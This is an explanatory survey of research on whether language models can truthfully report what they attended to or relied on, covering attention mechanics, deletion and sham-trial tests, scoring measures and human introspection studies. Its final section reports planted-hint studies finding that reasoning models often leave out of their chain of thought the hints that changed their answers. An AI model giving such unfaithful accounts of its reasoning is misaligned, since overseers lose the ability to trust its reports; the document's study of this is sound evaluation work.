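# Testing whether language models can report what they are attending to

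## What an attention report claims and how a test can check it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues text one piece at a time. When a user asks why it gave a certain answer, the model will usually name a phrase in the question or a factor it weighed. This is an attention report, a model's statement about what it is or was attending to. Some ways of supervising AI systems already rely on statements like this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of self-critique, which assumes that a model can audit the process behind its own output.

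A fluent report is weak evidence that the model examined anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, points out that training text contains many people describing their own thoughts, so a model can learn to talk like someone introspecting without introspecting. Researchers therefore compare the report with some other fact about the model, and choosing that fact is the first difficulty.

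### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a model reads the film review "The plot was not good", labels it negative, and then explains: "I focused on the word 'not'."

The explanation may be about attention weights, the numbers that set how much information a component called an attention head takes from each earlier position in the text. It is then true if the heads put large weights on the position of "not" while the model was producing the label. The explanation may instead be about reliance, which is how much a part of the input changes the model's output. An experimenter measures reliance by removing or altering that part. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 with "not" in place and 0.10 without it, the model relied heavily on "not", whatever the weights were. Or the explanation may be about held content, a concept active inside the model that need not appear in the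 text it is writing. The explanation is then true if a concept like "negation" was active in the network when the model wrote the label.

Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish these readings, and models learn from ordinary speech. A tester has to distinguish them, because the same sentence can be true about what the model relied on but false about its attention weights. Each reading has its own ground truth, the independent fact about the model's attention against which the tester scores the report.

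### What attention weights are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

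Much of the computation in a layer handles each position separately. Attention heads are what moves information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to the residual stream of another. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture of modern language models:

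softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked for all positions. To score how much one position should draw on another, the head takes the dot product of the first position's query with the other's key (the sum of the pairwise products of their entries) and divides it by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

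If we consider only three earlier tokens, "not", "good" and "plot", a head at the position where the model is about to write its label might give them scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's result is 0.67 times the value vector of "not", plus 0.24 times that of "good", plus 0.09 times that of "plot". Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by 2.72.

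Dot products tend to grow with the number of dimensions, d. Dividing them by √d helps keep the softmax from saturating, which would leave almost no gradient to learn from. With d = 64, the value Vaswani and colleagues used, the raw dot products in this example would have been 16, 8 and 0, and a softmax over those would give "not" more than 0.999 of the weight.

Attention weights may not show which positions matter most to a model's output. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) counts it among the advantages of the design that the weights provide "some interpretability". But the weights form a probability distribution over positions and must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output. By the middle layers, the stream at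 the position of "not" also carries information that earlier heads brought in from other words, so a weight on that position is no longer simply a weight on that word. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model among those Ferrara uses, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 sets of weights at every position. Anyone who wants a single figure for "the model's attention to 'not'" has to average these sets or choose among the heads.

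Experiments support this caution. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compared attention weights with causal importance, measured by intervening on the network. The weights were a reasonably good guide to which layers mattered but an unreliable guide to which individual heads did. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted differently worded passages into a model's context and recorded how much attention each passage drew and what the model then did. Attention followed how unusual the words were. A scrambled passage drew the most attention but had no effect on behaviour, while the only passage that had an effect, a conversational one in the first person, ranked third of five for attention. This second result comes from one layer with its heads averaged, which could have hidden an influential single head, but people tend to quote such averages when they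 describe a model's attention.

### Concept vectors, steering and probes

Testing reports about held content requires other tools, because the text may contain no word to delete and no position to look at. These tests usually start with a concept vector, a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept such as "bread". To make one for text in capitals, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recorded the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) on a prompt containing all-caps text and on a control prompt, then subtracted the control activations from the all-caps ones.

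Steering means adding such a vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model is running. This pushes the model towards the concept and gives the experimenter an internal state with known content. Concept injection, in which the experimenter plants a concept and asks the model about it, depends on having such a state.

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum and a threshold, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering, which pushes the activations along a chosen direction, shows that the direction can change the output, though a strong push may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

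Researchers can use a concept vector to measure held content. In one experiment from the Claude study, they told a model to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activations on the words of that sentence matched the "aquariums" vector. The concept was present in certain layers even though the sentence was unrelated to aquariums.

### What a valid test has to show

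A model's behaviour and its report must both depend on the attention that the report describes. If the model claims to have relied on "not", changing "not" must change the label. The report must also be one that would have named a different word if the model had relied on a different word. The Claude study calls this second requirement grounding and distinguishes it from accuracy. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it is repeating what it learned in training without inspecting itself.

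Neither one review nor 100 reviews of the same kind can establish grounding. If a tester collects 100 reviews in which "not" determines the label, and the model explains each with "I focused on the word 'not'", the model scores 100 out of 100. But it might well write the same thing about "Not only the cast but the script is superb", where deleting "not" leaves the label positive. The test needs cases in which the attention differs, so that a habitual or merely plausible answer would be wrong.

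A test gives a false pass when it scores a report as accurate even though the report does not depend on the attention it describes. The most common cause is plausible guessing. A model can name the negation in a hostile review, for example, because anyone who saw it would pick it out. A model may also read its own earlier output. After writing several sentences about bread, it can infer that it was attending to bread, as a reader could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) identifies a less obvious cause. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's internal states and found that the model could learn to predict them. Because the labels came from inside the model, this looked like self-knowledge. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these matched or beat the model, which shows that the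 labels could be predicted from the text. This is why tests need to check for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider given the same text could not work out.

A false fail is the opposite error, in which the test marks a report wrong although the model attended as it said, or had the information and did not state it. Confusing the three readings can by itself cause a false fail. If the model relied on "not" and says so, but the tester checks the claim against averaged attention weights that are higher on "plot", a true report fails. Deletion tests can also mislead. Removing "not" from "The plot was not good and I hated it" leaves the label negative because "hated" is enough on its own, but the model may still have used both words. Ferrara notes a similar effect among a network's components, where disabling one can lead others to compensate, so a component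 that was in use appears not to matter.

A low score can reflect a model's reluctance to cooperate as much as a lack of access to its own internal states. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better on them.

### Hits, false alarms and sham trials

Many tests ask the model for a yes-or-no report. On some trials, the experimenter alters the model's internal state and asks whether anything has changed. On other trials, called sham trials, the experimenter asks the same question without altering anything. The hit rate H is the share of altered trials on which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sham trials on which it answers yes.

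The standard way to combine the two comes from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A model with H = 0.70 and F = 0.20 has a d′ of about 1.37, while a model with H = 0.60 and F = 0.60 has a d′ of 0. Without sham trials, only H could be measured, and the second model would look almost as good as the first even though its answers carry no information.

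The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one altered trial and one sham trial at random; AUROC is the probability that the altered one received the higher detection score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(altered > sham) + ½ P(altered = sham)

Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. When the only scores are yes and no, the expression reduces to (1 + H − F)/2.

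| Answering pattern | H | F | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the trials apart | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| Says yes at the same rate throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always says yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rarely says yes, almost never wrongly | 0.20 | 0.005 | 1.73 | 0.60 |

The last row shows why H and F are worth reading separately. The cautious model has the highest d′ of the four, but its AUROC is well below the first model's, and it misses four changes in five. Rates of 0 and 1 cause another problem, because z is infinite there and analysts have to adjust them slightly inward. Ferrara trained one model specifically to detect interventions, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly. Its d′ of 5.15 is the value you get by counting half an error in each set of trials, so it depends as much on the number of trials as on the model.

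Small samples give imprecise estimates of d′. In Ferrara's simulation for 32 test items, the expected 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 wide, so an estimate of 1.37 would be compatible with anything from roughly 0.75 to 2.

Sham trials control for a model's general tendency to answer yes. They do not control for the intervention itself making a yes more likely, and they do not show that the model detected the particular change rather than some general disturbance. To address the second problem, Ferrara adds random alterations meant to disrupt the model's output as much as the real ones do.

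The choice of what to score can also cause a false fail. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every scorable trial when asked whether its computation had changed, so its yes-or-no report has an AUROC of exactly 0.500. But the confidence it attached to that answer was lower when there had been an intervention, and separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. A linear probe on the activations did better still, with 95.8% accuracy in one of the two models Ferrara probed and 75.0% in the other. It is correct to conclude that the model's yes-or-no answer tells us nothing about the change, but it would be a false fail to conclude that the model contains no trace of it. The probe doesn't show whether that trace was ever in a form the model could use to answer questions.

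### The human precedent

Psychologists ran into most of these problems decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people report poorly on what influences their judgments. In their own experiments, as in a test of reliance, they changed one part of the situation, measured the effect, and asked the person about it.

In one of them, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another experiment, students made the reverse mistake. They read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some got a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage changed the average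 emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not seen the passage predicted almost the same pattern of effects that its readers reported.

The resemblance between people's reports and observers' guesses became the central argument. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the 1977 paper describes, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed the influences from a one-line summary of each fact. For judgments of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the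 observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects, and the observers were about as accurate. Across all the judgments, the correlations between the women's reports and the observers' guesses ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying shared theories about what usually influences such judgments. Those theories happened to be right about intelligence. An accurate report is therefore evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can produce from a general description, so the 0.94 is not evidence of awareness.

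The evidence has limits, some of which the authors conceded. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. A shopper who cited the knit of the stockings may have been naming a real influence besides position, or may not have wanted to look silly. Each correlation in the applicant study rests on only five facts. A more serious limit is that the figures are group averages. The design didn't measure how spilled coffee affected each person, so a woman who knew that it put her off, unlike most people, would have got no credit for saying so.

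Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured people one at a time and got a different result. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to each person's choices. Stated and estimated weights correlated 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy also judged the weights, but their correlations were lower than the person's own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people do seem to know something about their own choices that a well-informed observer does not. The task probably made accurate reports easier, though, because the attributes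 were in plain view and participants knew from the start that they should watch how they chose. The result doesn't suggest that the stocking shoppers could have detected that an item's position on the right influenced their choice.

Individual reports are far easier to check in language models than in people. An experimenter can rerun the same review with "not" deleted and measure how much the model relied on that word when it gave that one report, but can't return a shopper to the same moment with the stockings in a different order. The experimenter can then show the review to an outside observer without access to the tested model's internal states, such as another model, a person or a simple classifier, and check whether the observer's guess is as accurate as the model's report.

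## Why a model might or might not know its own attention

A transformer's design limits what it could truthfully report about its attention, whatever it has learned to say. The limits differ for attention weights, reliance and held content.

### What an attention head passes on

An attention head adds only its weighted mixture of value vectors to the residual stream, so later layers never receive the weights themselves. To report the weights, a model would have to infer them from something else. The obvious source is the head's output, but different weights can often produce the same output.

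Suppose three earlier tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the head's output is

0.6(1, 0) + 0.2(1, 0) + 0.2(0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the output is again (0.8, 0.2). The head has put most of its weight on a different token, but if nothing else differs, everything the model computes afterwards is the same, including any sentence it writes about its attention.

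The example relies on two tokens having identical value vectors, but longer texts don't need this coincidence. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that the weights are generally not unique once a text has sufficiently more tokens than a value vector has dimensions. A text of n tokens has n unknown weights. The output provides at most d equations, where d is the length of a value vector, and the rule that weights sum to one provides one more. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In BERT, the Google language model they studied, d is 64, so a text of 100 tokens leaves at least 35. Weights also can't be negative, but softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so small changes in each of these directions are still possible.

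Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in this proof. Alternative weights count only if the head could have produced them, and a head computes its scores from queries and keys of limited length, which restricts the possible patterns. They concluded that weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still often not unique.

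Brunner and colleagues also split the weights into a part that affects the output, which they called effective attention, and a part that cancels out. In texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective attention equals the ordinary weights, but the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, for example, ordinary attention peaks at the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention does not. Effective weights can be negative, so they no longer form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a corrected version that does form one.

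A grounded attention report has to depend on what it describes. No report can depend on the part of the weights that cancels out, because that part doesn't affect anything the model writes. A tester who uses ordinary weights as ground truth may therefore mark a model down for lacking information that never left the attention head.

The proof concerns only what later layers could recover from a head's output, so it does not rule out a model knowing something about its attention weights. The residual stream still carries much of the information the head used to compute its queries and keys, so later layers could in principle repeat part of the calculation. Value vectors can also carry information about where they came from, in which case their mixture gives some indication of its sources.

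Attention weights can influence a report. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal state at one of ten positions and asked the model which position they had altered. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the answer. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to another position, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models they tested, though the effect was weaker in one of them. But they asked the model about the alteration, not about its attention. The heads' attention carried information to the answer, and the model could answer correctly without representing anything about where those heads were attending.

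A model is better placed to report held content than attention weights, because a concept in the residual stream is available to every later layer. Reliance is different because measuring how much the model relies on the word "not" requires comparing runs with and without it, and a single run provides only one of the two. The model may have learned how it usually treats negation, or may be able to approximate the missing run internally, but ordinary text generation doesn't require it to do either.

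### Why attention weights and reliance come apart

If attention weights showed how much a model relied on each word, a model with some access to them could use them to report which words it had relied on. Researchers have disagreed about that premise since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that altering the attention weights in text classifiers often had little effect on predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out an explanatory role for attention. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* summarizes their point as saying that weights can be informative without being the only possible explanation.

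Most of that debate concerned classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the question in models that write text. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. The largest bonus raised attention to these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and they seemed to get worse in a Llama model with 3 billion. In a fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve the models' predictions, so punctuation mattered even though raising attention to it did not help. The evidence is limited because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the lack of effect concerns distances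 of 40 to 90, and they ran each Llama test with only two random seeds.

A likely reason for such results is that a weight is only one of the things that determine a token's contribution. *Contribution Weights* (2026) breaks the contribution down into three factors:

contribution = attention weight × relative size of the value vector × its alignment with the output

Alignment matters because value vectors can oppose each other. If a head gives a weight of 0.4 each to tokens with values (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their contributions cancel, and 80% of the head's attention has no net effect on its output. In intervention experiments, this product identified the important tokens better than attention-based measures did.

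The difference can be large for attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their meaning. The first token of a text is often one. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in models that process both images and text. In models whose layers all attend to the full input, sinks within the image received 29–77% of the attention paid to the image, but their contribution was only 3–16% as large as the head's full output, and removing it barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, however, some layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and there the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size.

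Another difficulty is that words get mixed together in later layers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found that by the middle layers a token's vector was much less similar to its starting vector. They also shuffled the token vectors and found that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the words are related in the way it shows. Even so, Brunner and colleagues trained a simple mapping that could usually identify the original token from its later vector, although it did not always succeed in the last layers. They also found that the original token typically remained the largest single contributor to that vector.

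Attention weights can show what a model relied on if each attention head is given the right importance. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed tokens from the context, measured the effects, and used the results to learn how much each head's weights should count. Their estimates then matched those of methods that remove tokens many times for every new text. Averaging the heads is unreliable. So even a model with perfect access to its attention weights would need to know which heads mattered before it could say what it had relied on, and the researchers had to learn that from experiments on the model.

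### Could a model learn a separate picture of its attention?

A system might still know about its attention if some other part of it learned to track what the attention mechanism was doing. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain does this by building a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which it uses to predict and control where attention goes. The attention schema is usually compared to the body schema, a rough model of the body's position that helps the brain control movement without representing every muscle. Graziano also uses the theory to explain why people believe they are conscious, but the brain could have a model of its attention even if that explanation is wrong.

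If language models had attention schemas, their reports would probably be rough. A schema might let a model report that it was mainly focusing on the word "not", but it probably wouldn't include a particular head's exact attention weight, such as 0.67. A test that demanded exact weights would then wrongly fail models that have schemas.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, built the idea into small image-processing agents. Each agent learned to sort pictures into two classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some agents had an extra module that learned to predict the agent's own attention and to switch off some of its attention scores. Prediction made up 5% of these agents' training objective, and sorting made up the rest.

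The researchers then recorded attention patterns from some agents, the senders, and scrambled half of the patterns. They retrained the final layers of other agents, the receivers, to tell real patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Sender has a schema | Receiver has a schema | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80.87% |
| Yes | No | 70.61% |
| No | Yes | 54.58% |
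| No | No | 52.78% |

Schemas did not significantly affect how well agents sorted pictures or learned a new sorting task, so the extra module had not simply made them better learners. In another experiment, pairs of agents coloured an image together. They earned a shared reward for newly coloured pixels and lost some of it when they chose the same ones. Pairs in which both agents had schemas earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the agent without a schema gradually coloured more pixels while its partner held back. Farrell and colleagues took this as a sign that the partner with the schema had become easier to predict.

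The sender's schema has the biggest effect in the table, but that effect may have little to do with self-knowledge. The researchers recorded ordinary attention scores for senders without a schema, but for senders with one they recorded the scores after the module had set some of them to zero. Scrambling may be easier to spot in patterns with many zeros, whether or not the agent can predict its own attention. The effect of the receiver's schema is better evidence that modelling one's own attention helps with modelling another's, but it was only 10 points in one comparison and 2 in the other.

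These experiments show that a network can learn to predict its own attention if its designers reward it for doing so. They don't test attention reports, because none of the agents described its attention in words. Language models ordinarily learn to predict text, and whether they develop an attention schema along the way is an open question.

In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a model knows its own attention. Researchers would look inside the model for a variable that seems to represent its attention, then disturb that variable. If the model's priorities and its report both changed in predictable ways, this would suggest that the report described something inside the model and was not just a familiar kind of sentence from the training text. Normandale and colleagues call this a test for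 consciousness, but they limit it to access, report and self-monitoring and leave open the question of subjective experience. They note recent findings that large models can adjust their attention under internal noise, though a model could do that without being able to report on it.

The researchers have not run this test, and as described, a model could pass it without representing its own attention. Suppose they disturb a variable that represents bread. The model may then attend more to words about food and also say that it is thinking about bread. Its priorities and its report would both have shifted as predicted, even though the variable represents bread rather than attention to bread. A stricter test would also redirect some of the model's attention heads and check whether the supposed self-model changed to match. It would also help to disturb the self-model alone and see whether the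 report became wrong in the corresponding way, as you would expect if the report came from the self-model.

### What would count as success

The bread example raises the question of what has to happen inside a model for its report to count as introspection, which better measurements alone can't settle. Singh and colleagues set two conditions. One is privileged access, which rules out reports that someone could produce from the text alone. The other is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states. For example, "My judgement of the review was a guess" is about the judgement, while "The review is negative" is only about the review.

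Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that labels a review's sentiment is reading out an internal state, but nobody calls that introspection. They compare introspection to reflection in computer programs. Any program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

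Accurate reports can't show that a model meets this condition. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If interventions usually make activations larger, the rule will be reliable, and its output will depend causally on the internal state. But a system that really monitored itself would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They also acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally and don't claim the stronger kind.

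Jack Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds two criteria to accuracy and grounding. Internality requires that the model did not infer its state by reading its own output. Metacognitive representation requires that the model register the state internally before or while reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model to say "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The sentence is true, but the model may not have recognized its state. Lindsey concedes that his experiments test this second criterion only indirectly. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, so that the push to say "love" can't produce the answer by itself.

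This fourth criterion sounds similar to second-order computation, but it is easier to satisfy. Lindsey allows that the model may register only some property of the thought, such as that it is unusual in context. Singh and colleagues treat sensitivity to something unusual as the rival explanation, and their experiments suggest it could account for the results. Zou and colleagues agree with Lindsey. They accept detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer.

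Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require even less. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. As an example, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and use it to judge whether the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The temperature shaped the sentence, and the sentence informed the judgement, which is enough to meet their definition. They present this as an illustration and don't measure how often the model is right. When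 they asked about temperature without requesting a sample sentence, the model often denied having such a setting.

Comșa and Shanahan reject another example, in which a later Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included having "read the poem aloud several times", which the model could not have done. They think the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

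The definitions give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What produces the report | Comșa and Shanahan | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of how human writers describe their work | No | No | No |
| An inference about temperature from the model's own sentence | Yes | No | No |
| A detector of unusual activations | Yes | Probably | No |
| A state about the model's own processing, which it also uses to decide when to hedge | Yes | Yes | Probably |

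The temperature example fails the privileged-access condition because any reader could make the same inference from the sentence. Such a report may still be true and even useful.

The dispute over second-order computation matters in practice, even to someone who only wants to know whether to believe "I focused on the word 'not'." That person needs the report to change when the model's reliance on the word changes, and may not care what kind of state produces it. But a detector that responds to a side effect of a state, rather than to the state itself, will fail when one occurs without the other. Singh and colleagues suggest testing for this with cases in which activations are large although nobody has intervened, and cases in which someone has intervened without making them larger. They would also check whether the model uses the same information elsewhere, for instance to express less confidence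 in an answer when its processing has gone wrong.

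## Removing or changing the input the model says it used

If a model says that it relied on a particular word, an experimenter can delete the word and see whether the answer changes. In all the tests in this section, an attention report counts as a claim about reliance. The tests can't show whether an attention head put weight on the word, or whether the model represented some related concept internally.

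### The deletion test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of each possible answer.
2. Ask the model which words or passages mattered most.
3. Delete that text, keep everything else the same, and run the model again from the start.
4. Restore the text, delete something else of equal length, and run the model once more.
5. Compare the two changes in the output.

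Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the effect of a deletion as

effect of r = d(M(x), M(x∖r))

where x is the full input, r is the deleted part, M(x) is the model's output, and d measures how much two outputs differ. One choice for d is total variation distance, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses:

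d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the deletion, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common.

In the review "The plot was not good", deleting "not" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.10 and raised the probability of "positive" from 0.05 to 0.90, so the distance is ½(0.85 + 0.85) = 0.85. If deleting "plot" lowers the probability of "negative" only to 0.93, the distance for that word is 0.02, and a model that said it relied on "not" passes the test.

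The control deletion matters more in longer texts. Removing any 50 words from a long document might shift the output by 0.10, so only the part of the effect above 0.10 supports the model's report. Averaging over several control deletions is safer, because any one of them might remove something important by chance.

A tester can also keep the named text and delete the rest. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) describes a standard measure for each of the two tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the important words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. That study used attribution algorithms to choose the important words, but the same measures work for words that the model names itself.

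How the tester asks for the report can affect the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that requesting an explanation can lower a model's performance. If only the first run includes this request, some of the change between runs may come from the request, so it is better to record the answer before asking for an explanation. The tester should also limit how much the model can name, because a model that lists half the words in a review will usually include the important one. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) restricted explanations to one word.

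### A false fail and a false pass

Redundant text is the main reason why a true report fails a deletion test. Imagine that a model has to say when a bridge opened, and that two passages, A and B, both give the year as 1932. It takes the year from A and says so. The tester deletes passages and gets these results:

| Passages left in the input | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
| B only | 0.97 |
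| A only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting A lowers the probability by only 0.01, because the model now reads the year in B. The test marks the model's report as wrong even though it is true.

Deleting both passages lowers the probability by 0.68, which shows that the model needed at least one of them. A common refinement is to compute each passage's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the passages could be removed. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.01 while B is present and by 0.67 once B is gone, so its Shapley value is 0.34, the same as B's. Deleting passages therefore can't show which one the model read, because the table would look the same if the model had read B.

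Changing the text works better than deleting it, because a deletion lets the model fall back on the other passage, while a contradiction forces it to choose. The tester changes the year in A to 1957 and leaves B alone, then restores A and changes B instead. If the model answers 1957 the first time and 1932 the second, it followed A both times. However, the contradiction may make the model compare the passages when it would normally have read just one.

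The opposite error is a false pass, in which the model correctly guesses what it relied on. This is easier to miss because the report is true. For example, a model labels "The acting was not convincing" as negative and says it relied on "not". Deleting "not" flips the label and deleting "acting" does not, so the model did rely on "not". But any reader would have guessed the same word, and the model may have guessed too, by looking back at the review and choosing the word that ought to matter.

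Cases where the model relies on something unexpected are more informative. For example, deleting the director's name might flip a review's label because the model associates that director with bad films. If the model names the director when an outside observer would have picked an emotive adjective, it has reported something the observer missed. Testers can look for such cases by deleting each word in turn across many reviews and keeping the reviews in which the most influential word is not the obvious one.

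### Planting a hint

In a planted-hint test, the experimenter adds an influence instead of removing one. The model first answers a question without a hint. The experimenter then adds a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark by a professor, and if the model switches, checks whether its explanation mentions the hint. A model is less likely to pass this test by guessing, because a plausible explanation of a chemistry answer would discuss chemistry and leave out the professor's remark.

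The explanation in these tests is usually the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This differs from a report the model gives afterwards in reply to a question, and researchers may not have asked the model to list its influences.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They biased models, for example by arranging the answers in earlier examples into a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the biases systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations.

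In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the work. The rates were lower on harder questions. When the hint presented the answer as the result of unauthorized access to a system, Anthropic reports rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

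Young repeated the design in 2026 with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. How often models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when it was an answer suggested by the user, but 35.5% of the time when it was an answer attributed to the model itself earlier in the conversation.

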